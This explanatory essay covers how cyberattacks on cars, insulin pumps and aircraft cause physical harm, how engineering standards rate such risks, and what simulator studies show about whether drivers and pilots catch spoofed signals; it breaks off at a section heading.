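# Hacking machines that decide for themselves: when a cyberattack becomes physical harm

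## What separates a machine that advises from one that acts?

A cyberattack is an attempt to spy on, disable or mislead a computer system. For most of the history of computing, attackers stole records, locked files or emptied accounts, and the damage stayed inside the computer. Computers now also brake cars, steer ships, hold aircraft level and pump drugs into patients, so an attacker who misleads one of them can hurt someone. How badly that person is hurt depends a good deal on whether someone decides what to do with the computer's output before it has a physical effect.

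An *advisory system*, such as a navigation app, informs or recommends, and a person decides and acts. *Supervised automation* acts by itself while a person watches, ready to step in. An *autonomous system* decides and acts with nobody able to correct it in time.

Robotaxis are the autonomous systems that most people will meet first. In the United States, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened driverless rides in 14 cities by September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It has kept to surface streets since California barred it from freeways in November (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, was operating or testing in 30 cities by October, with driverless operation in Shenzhen and Dubai and trials in London and Hong Kong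 (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

### The loop and the person in it

All of these machines run the same loop. Sensors measure something, such as the distance to the car ahead or the sugar in a patient's blood. A computer compares the measurement with a goal and picks a command. An *actuator*, such as a brake, steering motor or pump, turns the command into movement. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. *Autonomous Vehicle* (Chattopadhyay and Lam, 2018) treats the self-driving car as one of a large family of machines built on this loop, and notes that the loop can run with full autonomy or with a human somewhere in it.

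False data does more damage in a loop than in a single calculation. Suppose a cruise control system gets a reading that puts the car ahead farther away than it is. The software speeds up to close the extra distance. On the next cycle the real gap is smaller, but if the false reading persists, the software doesn't ease off. Feedback, which normally corrects small errors, now keeps bringing the car closer to the one ahead. A person can break the cycle, given enough time and some other source of information, such as the view through the windshield.

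SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, which are the usual terms for describing a person's role in a road vehicle. The first three columns below follow its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The last column matches the levels to the terms above.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person must do | Arrangement |
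|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment (blind spot warning, automatic emergency braking) | Drive | Advisory, except for the braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed (lane centering or adaptive cruise control) | Drive, and supervise constantly | Supervised automation |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Drive, and supervise constantly | Supervised automation |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions (traffic jam chauffeur) | Take over when the feature requests it | In between |
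| 4 | Drives under limited conditions (local driverless taxi) | Nothing | Autonomous |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | Autonomous |

Level 3 is the awkward one. The person may stop supervising until the feature requests a takeover, so the safeguard works only if the software detects that something is wrong. Software running on false data may detect nothing. For a hacked car, then, Level 3 sits closer to Level 4 than to Level 2. Chattopadhyay and Lam draw their main line in the same place: up to Level 2 a human monitors the road, and from Level 3 the system does. (Their table also keeps a human as the fallback at Level 4. SAE International's chart rules that out, since a Level 4 feature never requires anyone to take over and the car may have no pedals or steering wheel.)

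The full standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so the same car can run at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in town. A level also describes the role that the design gives the driver, whatever the driver actually does. Somebody who stops watching the road with cruise control on still counts as the driver. Experiments are needed to find out how well people keep watch in practice.

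More important for security, the SAE standard leaves automatic emergency braking out of its scale because it intervenes only for a moment. Yet a car with emergency braking and no other automation still contains a computer that can apply the brakes without the driver's approval, which an attacker could exploit. The SAE level is therefore a poor guide to how much of the car the software can physically control, though it does indicate who is there to correct a mistake.

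### Kinds of attack

Security specialists sort attacks by what the victim loses: confidentiality (the secrecy of data), availability (a system that works when needed) or integrity (the correctness of data and commands). *When Hacking Could Enable Murder*, a CNN essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016), applies this scheme to driverless cars that exchange messages with each other and with the road. An eavesdropper could learn where the cars are going and maybe who is inside. An attack on availability could keep your car, or everyone's, from starting. An attack on integrity could feed the cars false information and make them crash into each other or into nearby walls.

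For a machine that moves, the correctness of its data and commands matters most, because errors in them can cause the wrong movement. Stealing a car's data does not make the car move. A car that loses its data can usually stop, and engineers can plan for that stop in advance. A car with false data or commands keeps running, with full engine power and braking force, but does the wrong thing. The error may also go unnoticed, because a wrong number on a working screen, unlike a blank screen, looks normal. Chattopadhyay and Lam write that an attacker who breaches the integrity of an autonomous vehicle can potentially take control of it.

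The ranking has exceptions. In a 2018 interview, Pacific Standard's *How to Keep the Internet of Things From Killing Us All*, Schneier said he was much more scared of a hacker disabling his car's brakes than of one turning on its microphone. He classed the brake case as an attack on availability, which fits the textbook definition, and the result could be as deadly as any false command. Loss of availability is mild only when the machine can safely do nothing, and an aircraft in flight can't just stop.

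An attacker can corrupt data from inside the machine or from outside it. Breaking in means entering the machine's computers or internal network, perhaps through a wireless link or the connection to the manufacturer, then altering software or issuing commands. *Spoofing* means sending false signals, such as counterfeit satellite navigation signals, that a receiver or sensor takes for real ones, without entering the system. In office computing, the word often has the narrower sense of impersonating a user. A break-in leaves something to find and remove, whereas after spoofing the software may be exactly as the manufacturer shipped it, having processed bad input as its programmers intended.

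Autonomy widens both routes. Chattopadhyay and Lam argue that security risks rise with the level of automation, partly because a car at Level 3 or above needs more sensors and communication devices. A more autonomous car therefore has more places to attack and fewer people to catch the result. The extra sensors also give the software more data to cross-check, but that helps only if somebody designed it to do so.

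### A ladder of harm

Attacks can be ranked roughly by the harm they do. The mildest cause a nuisance, such as a corrupted spreadsheet, followed by those that cause a loss of service, such as a car that will not start. Next is property damage. In the Pacific Standard interview, Schneier gives the example of his thermostat, which would ruin his pipes if it failed in a Minneapolis winter. More serious attacks could injure or kill one person, as when a hacker turns up the morphine on an internet-connected hospital drip. The worst could kill many people at once, by targeting an airliner or a passenger ship, or by feeding false information to a large number of cars together.

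How high an attack can climb depends first on what the actuator can do. A home thermostat runs without supervision for weeks, which makes it more autonomous than most cars on the road, and yet the likely worst case is a cold house and a plumber's bill. A car puts more than a ton of metal among pedestrians. Autonomy over something weak and slow is mostly harmless. (Engineers who rate vehicle hazards formally also count *controllability*, how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once something has gone wrong.)

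Harm on one rung can lead to harm on another. Schneier's essay describes a hypothetical city whose 911 service goes down for a day. That would be classed as lost service, but people would very likely die as a result.

A hacked advisory system is not always less dangerous than one that acts. Schneier worries less about someone reading his hospital records than about someone changing his blood type in them. A medical record has no actuator, so it can kill only if a person trusts it and acts on it. A doctor in a hurry may well do that unless somebody tests the blood again. People can ignore bad advice if they have a reason to doubt it, but a competent attacker will try to avoid raising doubt.

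### Where the contrast comes from

The comparison between a hacked computer and a hacked vehicle has been around for about a decade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, used it in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated introduction for the general public that refers back to a 2015 conference. A crashed or hacked laptop may be little more than "a minor nuisance," the institute wrote, but it matters far more that an AI system does what people want when it controls a car, an aircraft, a pacemaker, a power grid or an automated trading system. The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) doesn't make the laptop comparison, but it already lists deliberate subversion as one reason an AI system might not do what people want.

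In a CNN essay in January 2016, Schneier reported that two senior American intelligence officials, James Clapper and Mike Rogers, had told Congress in 2015 that they rated threats to integrity and availability well above the theft of secrets. His book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* came out in September 2018. "Attacks are no longer just about data, they now affect life and property," Schneier (2018) wrote in *New Book Announcement*, citing cars, medical devices, power plants and drones among his examples. He told Pacific Standard that the book's title was deliberately provocative and that we are probably not all going to die. In the University of Minnesota's *Researchers urge ‘digital guardrails’ to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks* (2026), the computer scientist Zhi-Li Zhang also said that a hacked automated vehicle can become a life-or-death problem, whereas a hacked computer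 may cost you money.

The laptop comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, though, because a driverless car differs from a laptop both in being able to move and in having no driver. Schneier's argument rests mostly on the movement and would also apply to a car with a driver. The Future of Life Institute's list even includes a trading system, which has no physical power. To measure the effect of removing the person, one has to compare machines with the same physical power that differ only in whether a person or the machine makes the decision.

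### One false reading, with and without the patient

Insulin treatment allows almost exactly that comparison. People with diabetes who take insulin match the dose to their blood glucose. Too little leaves blood sugar high and can end in ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids. Too much causes hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar, which brings sweating, dizziness and weakness, and can kill in severe cases.

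A simplified rule for correcting high blood sugar is:

dose = (reading − target) ÷ sensitivity

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose. Suppose a patient has a target of 120 milligrams per deciliter, a sensitivity of 50, and a true glucose level of 120, so the right correction is zero. If an attacker changes the reading to 200, the rule gives (200 − 120) ÷ 50, or 1.6 units, whether a person or a machine does the arithmetic. That dose will lower the true level by 80, to about 40, which is a medical emergency.

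Suppose the false reading reaches a patient who decides the dose herself. She may inject the 1.6 units, in which case having a human in the loop has not helped so far. But she knows what she ate and how she feels, and if 200 seems odd she can test again with another meter. If she does inject, she may well feel the symptoms of low blood sugar and take sugar before she doses again.

If the same reading goes to a pump that doses automatically, the pump delivers insulin without any information about what the patient ate for lunch. Her true glucose level starts to fall, but a few minutes later the reading is still 200, so a crude controller delivers more. (Better controllers track the insulin already given and cap the total.) The patient may be asleep. In the first case, she provided a second source of evidence and a pause between doses, though a patient who always injects whatever the meter implies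 would provide only the pause.

Real insulin pumps have had related security holes. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned that a stranger could connect wirelessly to certain nearby Medtronic pumps and change their settings, so that they delivered too much insulin or stopped delivering it (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). This attack uses a false command instead of a false glucose reading, but it leads to the same wrong dose. An estimated 4,000 patients in the United States used the pumps, according to a figure reported by the American Hospital Association (2019). By November the FDA had put the recall in its most serious class, and Healthcare Purchasing News' *Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps have Class I recall for cybersecurity risks* (2019) listed death among the possible outcomes.

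The FDA knew of no reports of injured patients when it issued the warning, and AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019), a notice for endocrinologists, repeated this a day later. Medtronic wrote to its customers about the problem again in January 2023, according to the FDA's recall record. The lack of reported injuries is some evidence that such attacks are rare, which makes sense when the attacker has to get close to one of a few thousand people. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because low blood sugar from a tampered pump resembles low blood sugar from a misjudged meal, and few people would suspect a crime and report it.

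Medtronic could not fix the affected pumps with new software, so it offered replacements. Until those arrived, the stopgap was to have patients oversee the pumps again. The FDA advised them to pay attention to alarms, monitor their glucose closely and immediately cancel any dose they had not intended.

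## How do engineers rate the harm a hacked vehicle could do?

The FDA's advice to pump users assumed that an attentive patient could prevent much of the harm, but the agency did not say how much. Car engineers do rate how much an attentive person helps, using a method from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics published in 2011 and revised in 2018. The standard covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake, but not attacks. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) lists this omission among the standard's shortcomings for self-driving cars. Still, the people who later designed ratings for attacks borrowed so much from the standard that their methods are hard to understand without it.

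### Three ratings and a letter

An engineer first lists what the vehicle does, then works out how each function could go wrong. Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, give the guide words that prompt this step, among them "unintended," "late," "more" and "inverted." Brakes can act late, for example, or when nobody wanted them. The engineer pairs each malfunction with a driving situation, such as unintended braking on a busy highway, and rates the pair on three scales:

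- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very often) and describes how common the driving situation is.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The yardstick is an average driver who is fit to drive and has had ordinary training.

Together these three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. The level below A is "QM," for quality management, which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. Schildbach's shortcut for finding the level is to add the three digits. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any of the scales, gives QM.

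For the highest severity, S3, the table in Abbaspour and colleagues' paper reads:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The letter determines how much work the manufacturer has to do. For example, Schildbach gives a target for random hardware failures of 10 per billion hours of operation at level D and 100 at levels B and C.

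### What time to react is worth

Companies seldom publish these analyses. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one, for a driverless vehicle that follows a road crew along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. One hazard is that the vehicle drifts off the shoulder into the right-hand lane, where cars are going much faster and a collision could kill someone (severity S3). The exposure rating is E4 because the vehicle works beside traffic on every deployment.

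If the vehicle drifts sideways slowly, at about 0.4 meters per second, the drivers coming up behind can easily brake or steer around it. This rates C1, so the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is level B. If the steering instead turns further than the design allows, the vehicle cuts quickly across the motorway and the other drivers have little chance of avoiding it. This rates C3, which raises the sum to 10 and the level to D. The possible deaths and the traffic are the same in both cases, so the level rises by two only because the other drivers have less time to react.

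Stolte and colleagues made use of this. They limited how far the steering could turn in automated operation, so that an ordinary lane-keeping fault would produce only the slow drift, and the rating for lane keeping fell from D to B. The D did not disappear, however. It moved to the steering limit, which now has to be extremely reliable. (It is also what an attacker would most want to disable.)

In this example, the people who react are in other cars. The same analysis also covers trips to the work site, when the vehicle has its own driver. If it accelerates by itself toward the vehicle ahead, the severity is S3 and the exposure E4, but the team chose C0 because the driver would brake by instinct and has time to do so. The result is QM, the lowest rating on the scale. With nobody at the pedals and C3 instead of C0, the same fault would be rated D, the highest. When the steering turns fully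 by itself at road speed, the team gave C3 even with a driver aboard, because in the steering supplier's experience nobody can control that.

Designers generally assign C3 from SAE Level 3 upward. Schildbach's reason is that the person in the car may be unable to control it at all, perhaps because they are blind, have another disability, or never learned to drive. At Level 3 somebody can still drive, but that person may be looking at something else when the fault occurs.

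Stolte and colleagues agree that controllability is very low in Level 4 and 5 vehicles with passengers, but they write that in a vehicle with nobody aboard, it depends on the surrounding traffic. Their own Level 4 vehicle got several ratings of C1, mostly because it moves slowly. If it failed to stop for a person standing in front of it, that person could step aside. Low speed can therefore partly make up for the lack of a driver, but a robotaxi travelling at 60 km/h wouldn't have that advantage.

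### Putting an attacker into the rating

EVITA, a European research project, adapted this scheme for attacks. The project began in 2008, and its partners included BMW, Bosch and Continental. It made three main changes, published in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009).

First, severity became a set of four scores, each from 0 to 4, for safety, privacy, financial loss and interference with the vehicle's operation. An attack that tracks drivers without endangering them can score 4 for privacy and 0 for safety. The safety scale also has a new top class for life-threatening or fatal injuries in more than one vehicle, whereas ISO 26262 puts one death and forty deaths in the same class.

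Second, attack probability replaced exposure. The analyst scores the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires, then adds up the points. A low total means the attack is easy and gets a probability score of 5, while a total of 25 or more gets a 1. The analyst uses the score of the hardest step when an attack requires several, and the score of the easiest route when there are alternatives.

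Third, controllability counts only for threats to safety, on a scale from C1 (a normal human response normally avoids the accident) to C4 (no human response can make a difference). For the highest safety severity, 4, the project's table gives these risk levels:

| Attack probability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 |
| C2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 |
| C3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R7+ |
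| C4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R7+ | R7+ |

One of the attacks that Ruddle and colleagues worked through is "unauthorized brake." The car has a function that brakes when it learns of an emergency ahead, and the attacker supplies false evidence of one. The team gave it a safety severity of 4, since several vehicles could crash into each other, and a probability of 4 for the easiest route. They judged controllability to be poor, C3, which gives R7. A driver who could normally deal with the sudden braking (C1) would bring the risk down to R5. With nobody able to respond (C4) it becomes R7+, a class that the team describes as unlikely to be acceptable. So the method does make the driverless case worse, by one step compared with a driver who struggles and by three compared with a driver who copes. (There are three steps from R5 to R7+ because the table lumps everything above 7 together.)

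Assumptions about the driver affect the severity ratings as well as controllability. Ruddle and colleagues also considered an attack that prevents this same automatic braking. They gave it a safety severity of 0 because they assumed drivers would see the danger and brake for themselves, leaving only a commercial risk, R4. For a driverless car with no other means of stopping in time, 0 would be far too low. They treated delayed and false danger warnings the same way. Somebody who reused these ratings for a robotaxi and changed only the controllability column would miss the problem, because controllability isn't assessed for threats with a safety severity of 0.

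### The current standard leaves the driver out

Car makers now work mainly with ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known by its number, ISO/SAE 21434. It has analysts rate the impact of an attack on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. They also rate *attack feasibility*, meaning how easy the attack is, from very low to high. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe how to combine them, but it offers an example matrix, which Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce:

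| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This table has no row or column for controllability. The standard tells analysts to derive the safety impact from ISO 26262, but its worked example links that impact to severity. The software vendor itemis points out that the example rates a front collision as severe and lists it with S3. An analyst who expects the driver to prevent most crashes could choose a lower impact rating, but readers couldn't then tell how much the rating depended on the driver.

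In the false braking attack, for example, the hardest step scored 11 points on EVITA's scale, which counts the time, expertise and other things an attack requires. One of the methods that ISO/SAE 21434 suggests for rating feasibility uses nearly the same scale and treats anything up to 13 points as high feasibility. A severe impact and high feasibility give a risk value of 5, whether the car has an alert driver, a sleeping one or none. A harder version of the attack, with medium feasibility, would get a 4 in all three cases.

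Railway engineers have a similar scheme, CLC/TS 50701. As Unger and colleagues describe it, the likelihood of an attack depends on how easily the attacker can reach the system and how much effort it takes to exploit the flaw. A matrix then combines that likelihood with an impact rating. Again, there is no separate entry for what a train driver or signaller could do about the attack.

Leaving the driver out is a defensible and cautious choice if the aim is to decide what to protect. A manufacturer can't lower a risk rating by assuming the driver will step in, when that driver may be looking at a phone. But the main rating standard for car security therefore can't show how much worse an attack becomes when there is no driver. Some researchers do include the driver's ability to prevent harm. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) adds this factor, called controllability,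 as a third parameter to the matrix of impact and feasibility whenever an attack threatens safety.

### Attackers choose the moment

Exposure is the part of ISO 26262 that applies least well to attacks. It makes sense for faults because a chip's failure doesn't depend on traffic, so a fault that is dangerous only in a rare situation will usually happen at some other time. But an attacker can wait for the rare situation or create it.

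In one example from Stolte and colleagues' analysis, their vehicle might mistake another slow vehicle for the one it is supposed to follow and drift into traffic. Severity and controllability are S3 and C1, the same as for the ordinary slow drift. But other vehicles hardly ever crawl along a hard shoulder for long, so the exposure is E1 instead of E4 and the level is QM instead of B. That is reasonable if the slow vehicle is there by coincidence, but if somebody puts it there on purpose, how rarely that happens by chance is irrelevant and the rating should be B. For an equally severe hazard that nobody can control, the same correction would turn an A into a D.

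The security methods avoid this error by leaving exposure out. Ruddle and colleagues also assume that somebody will carry out every possible attack that brings even a small benefit. Their "attack probability" is therefore the chance that an attack succeeds once someone tries it, and a high score does not mean that attacks will be frequent.

Dropping the exposure rating solves only part of the problem, because the attacker's choice of moment also affects controllability and severity. A driver who could handle sudden braking on an empty road in daylight may have no chance on a wet bend with a truck close behind. An attacker who can choose the bend leaves the driver less able to control the car than the average driver would be, and one who waits for heavy traffic also makes the harm more severe. To be safe, analysts would have to rate each attack in the worst situation the attacker could reach.

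How precisely an attacker can choose the moment of harm depends on the attack. Somebody with a live connection to the car and a view of its position can time a command to the second, while somebody who tampered with the car in a garage months earlier may have little idea where it will be when the tampering takes effect. Assuming the worst moment is therefore a precaution, and it will overstate the danger of some attacks.

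A good safety level doesn't prove that a component is secure. Breier and Hou (2026) note in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that researchers have disturbed the computations of microcontrollers certified to level D, which have duplicated processors that compare results. That duplication protects against random errors rather than an attacker's deliberate interference.

### Labels that look like measurements

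All of these ratings are ordered labels. S3 is worse than S1, but nobody has shown that it is three times as bad, or that the step from C1 to C2 matters as much as the step from C2 to C3. Yet the rules add them up as if they were quantities. ISO 26262's table is equivalent to a sum, as Schildbach's shortcut makes plain. EVITA's safety table turns out to follow one as well:

risk level = severity + attack probability + controllability − 4

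Results below zero count as R0 and results above 7 as R7+. For the false braking attack with C3, the result is 4 + 4 + 3 − 4 = 7. The formula gives one step of controllability the same weight as one step of severity, whatever the attack. This weighting is a convention for ranking threats, so a rise from R5 to R7 does not mean 40 percent more risk.

The labels depend heavily on who assigns them, even within EVITA's own team. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, a shorter conference paper from the project by Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, rates the same false braking attack. All six of its authors also worked on the long report. The paper keeps the attack probability at 4 but puts the safety severity at 2 instead of 4, and controllability at C2 instead of C3. The resulting risk is 4 instead of 7, a gap as large as the method's entire difference between a driver who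 copes and no driver at all.

Feasibility ratings have the same weakness. Breier and Hou used the point scale from ISO/SAE 21434 to rate one hardware attack, which uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a chip while it verifies its software. The attack could receive any of the four feasibility levels, and its risk value for a major impact ranged from 1 to 4. For the same chip, the result depended on whether someone had already published the method and whether the attacker owned the car or had to remove and replace a part unnoticed. Two other methods that the standard suggests give every attack requiring physical access the lowest feasibility rating, however weak the protection.

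More experience may not fix this. Stolte and colleagues could support a few of their exposure ratings with data, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the shoulder, but they rated severity and controllability purely by expert judgment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, blame bias and subjective assumptions for inconsistent results in manual threat ratings. Their system of language models maps possible attacks and rates the risks. In four car projects, it found 11 attack paths that the team then confirmed by testing. This is good evidence that software can find attacks that people overlook, but much weaker evidence about the ratings, since a successful test shows that an attack works without measuring how many people it would hurt or how well a driver would cope.

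The rankings are still useful for deciding which weakness to fix first. Finding out how much the driver contributes would require measuring how often people catch a fault in time.

### Rating a car that has no driver

If every driverless car gets C3, the rating no longer separates a well-designed one from a bad one. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to restore the distinction. Several of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. For Levels 4 and 5, they would assess two things instead of the driver's reactions.

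*Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, before the fault causes harm. It runs from T0 (a seamless switch to a full backup) to T3 (no workable backup). *Predictability* is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do, from P0 (good) to P3 (poor). The two combine into a class from C0 to C3:

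C = T + penalty, with a maximum of 3

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A truck with a reliable but limited backup (T1) and clear behavior (P1) would get C1. If its behavior were too erratic to anticipate (P3), it would get C3, as if it had no backup.

Shinde and colleagues propose reporting the new class beside the official controllability rating as extra evidence, and they rule out using it to lower a vehicle's safety level. They present the formula as an illustration that still needs calibration. Perhaps the most useful part of the proposal is a separate record of the gap between the backup that the designers planned and the one that tests support. For example, the designers may plan for a truck to pull onto the shoulder, but the shoulder may be blocked.

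Predictability fits Stolte and colleagues' finding that, on the motorway, the people able to prevent a crash were in the other cars. Transferability is harder to apply to attacks because the proposal concerns faults, and the evidence for it would come from tests in which engineers deliberately break something and time the response. A backup that works in those tests may fail against an intruder who can reach both it and the main system through the same network. If the intruder sends false data that looks normal, the vehicle may never switch to its backup.

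## How much of an attack does a person in the loop catch?

A person watching a machine is a backup too, and can fail the same way, by never noticing that anything is wrong. Engineers assume a certain level of human skill in their ratings. Experiments and accident reports show how skilled people actually are, and they give little support to the idea that a hacked system that only gives advice is harmless because people can ignore it.

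### Drivers who followed a false map

A car's satellite navigation only advises the driver. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) tried to spoof it without the driver noticing. A random false position is easy to spot, because the app soon calls for a left turn where there is no road. Their software looked for false positions that would produce a route with the same shape as real streets nearby. Each "turn right" then came at an actual right turn, but the driver ended up in the wrong place. They tested this on their own car, which finished more than 2 kilometers from its destination on both routes. But the driver was one of the researchers and deliberately obeyed every instruction, so the test showed only that the signals worked, not whether an unsuspecting driver would notice.

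To find out whether other people would notice a false route, the researchers put 40 volunteers in the United States and China at a driving simulator with a street map of Budapest. The volunteers thought they were testing the software. They delivered packages to the same address up to four times using Google Maps on a phone, first on a rainy night and last on a clear day. Drivers could have noticed that the false route included a highway, while the correct one used only local roads. Thirty-eight people drove to the wrong place all four times. The other two caught on, so the attack was detected twice in 155 drives.

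Both of those people had compared the map with the road. One saw a gas station beside the highway he was on while his phone showed a local street without one, and he then checked the street signs. The other noticed the mismatch between highway and local road on his first trip. Everyone else could have seen the same things, but few of the American participants said they normally relied on written information such as street names. Most followed the voice or the arrows and road shapes, which the attack kept plausible.

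Almost everyone noticed the phone lose its signal for about 30 seconds as the attack began, but they kept driving and went on following the phone's directions when the signal came back. In interviews, 95 percent said that GPS had failed them before. Psychologists use the term *overtrust in automation* for relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies, but the drivers' reasoning was understandable, because a lost signal had always been a harmless glitch and this one looked the same.

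The 95 percent success rate comes from only 40 people, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 84 and 99 percent. The participants were mostly young, and over half had driven for less than three years. They steered with a keyboard and mouse, and one remarked that in the game "you are afraid of nothing." On the other hand, half had a background in computer science, which should have made them harder to fool. The result also applies only to unfamiliar towns, where drivers can't check the directions against memory. The Americans rated how often they use navigation on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged 7.85 for unfamiliar places and 4.55 for familiar ones.

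### The wrong way down a highway

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether false directions could endanger a driver. They ran their route search on records of 600 real taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston, and for 599 of them it found at least one false route with a wrong-way segment. For about 90 percent of the trips, it found a wrong-way segment on a highway.

These figures count routes on a map. Nobody drove them, even in the simulator, so combining them with the simulator result doesn't show that 95 percent of drivers would enter a highway against the traffic. Most would probably refuse at the ramp, where they would see signs, arrows and oncoming headlights. The drivers in the simulator overlooked a gas station, but an oncoming truck is harder to overlook. A driver who doesn't know the area might well turn the wrong way onto a badly marked one-way street at night, when there is no traffic.

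A driverless car that checked its planned route against its cameras would also reject the route, assuming that its designers gave the cameras priority over the map and nobody had fooled the cameras too. A car that relied only on its GPS position and map would follow the route. Zeng and colleagues write that the attack could work on self-driving cars that rely on GPS, though they tested none. For this attack, then, having a person in the loop matters less than having a source of information other than GPS, which a person usually gets by looking out of the window.

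### Three false signals in the cockpit

Airline pilots train for equipment failures, so they should do better than drivers in a strange town. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested this in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020) with 30 pilots who were or had recently been qualified on the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew three half-hour simulator flights, with a wireless attack on a different safety system in each. All of them kept the aircraft safe, but their responses varied a lot.

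The ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm if the aircraft is approaching terrain too fast. The attack set off "Terrain, terrain, pull up" just before landing, at 450 to 500 feet. Procedure allows pilots that low to ignore the alarm if they are certain of their position, and ten ignored it and landed. Seven of the ten had recognized it as false, and five said they could disregard it because the weather was good. The other 20 broke off the landing and climbed. On average, they descended to 404 feet before the aircraft began to rise. At a normal descent rate of about 700 feet per minute, that is roughly four to eight seconds after the alarm. This fast response was also what the attacker wanted. On their second approach, 11 of the 20 switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one climbed away again before switching it off on the third. In all, 12 of the 30 pilots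 ended the flight with the warning system off.

The collision avoidance system, TCAS, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. If an aircraft gets too close, TCAS issues a command to climb, descend or hold, and the pilot must comply within seconds. The researchers faked up to ten approaching aircraft for each pilot. All but one of the pilots obeyed the commands for as long as the system issued them. On average, they followed 4.5 commands before switching TCAS to a setting that reports traffic without giving commands. By the end, 15 had TCAS on that setting, 11 had switched it off and four still had it fully on. Six made extra maneuvers to avoid the false traffic, and two returned to their departure airport.

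Most of these pilots realized the traffic was false. Some said they get one such command a year at most, but here they got several within half an hour. They obeyed anyway, because obeying is compulsory and wrongly ignoring a command can cause a midair collision. Their doubts helped little unless they were strong enough to make them break that rule. Twenty-eight of the 30 felt that the attack made the flight less safe, because sudden climbs can injure people who aren't wearing seat belts and can bring the aircraft close to real traffic.

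The last attack was on landing guidance. A radio beam called the glide slope leads aircraft down to the runway at an angle of about 3 degrees. The attacker's copy led to a point 2.05 kilometers too far along, so an aircraft following it flew parallel to the correct path but too high by

2,050 m × tan 3° ≈ 107 m

No alarm sounded, and many pilots said everything seemed fine at first. But a row of four lights beside the runway shows two red and two white from the correct path, and four white from too high. The pilots could see the lights only after they came out of the cloud, at around 1,000 feet. Four pilots then corrected by eye and landed. The other 26 gave up the approach, on average at 930 feet and 1.1 miles from touchdown, with a little over a minute left.

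This was the best case for the human safeguard, because everyone caught the error and had other ways to land. Six of the 26 flew the next approach by eye, and eight used only the sideways part of the radio guidance. Nine switched to a GPS-based approach, which would have been a poor choice if the attacker had also been spoofing GPS.

### What the pilots' results leave open

Each participant flew alone with generic controls, whereas a real airliner has two pilots, and a second pilot might have sped up the diagnosis. The participants also knew that the study was about cyberattacks, though not which ones, which probably made them more suspicious than a crew on an ordinary working day. These differences could bias the results in opposite directions, so I would not trust any single percentage to hold in airline service.

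The researchers aimed their attacks at disruption and avoided any that might end in a crash. Several pilots pointed out that a false touchdown point short of the runway would be far more dangerous than one too far along it. An attack in fog thick enough to require an automatic landing would also be far more dangerous, because the lights beside the runway would appear very late or not at all. The study therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that trained pilots with a view of the runway and a minute to spare will catch a bad glide slope. Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study of six attacks on navigation and flight management, in which pilots identified most during the flight and missed some.

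The false alarms also did harm by making pilots trust the system too little. One pilot compared the collision warnings to "crying wolf." An attacker who wants to disable a safety system may not need to break into it, because the crew will switch it off after enough false alarms. Each pilot who switched it off had a sensible reason, but would no longer have received a real warning.

### When the autopilot obeys the command

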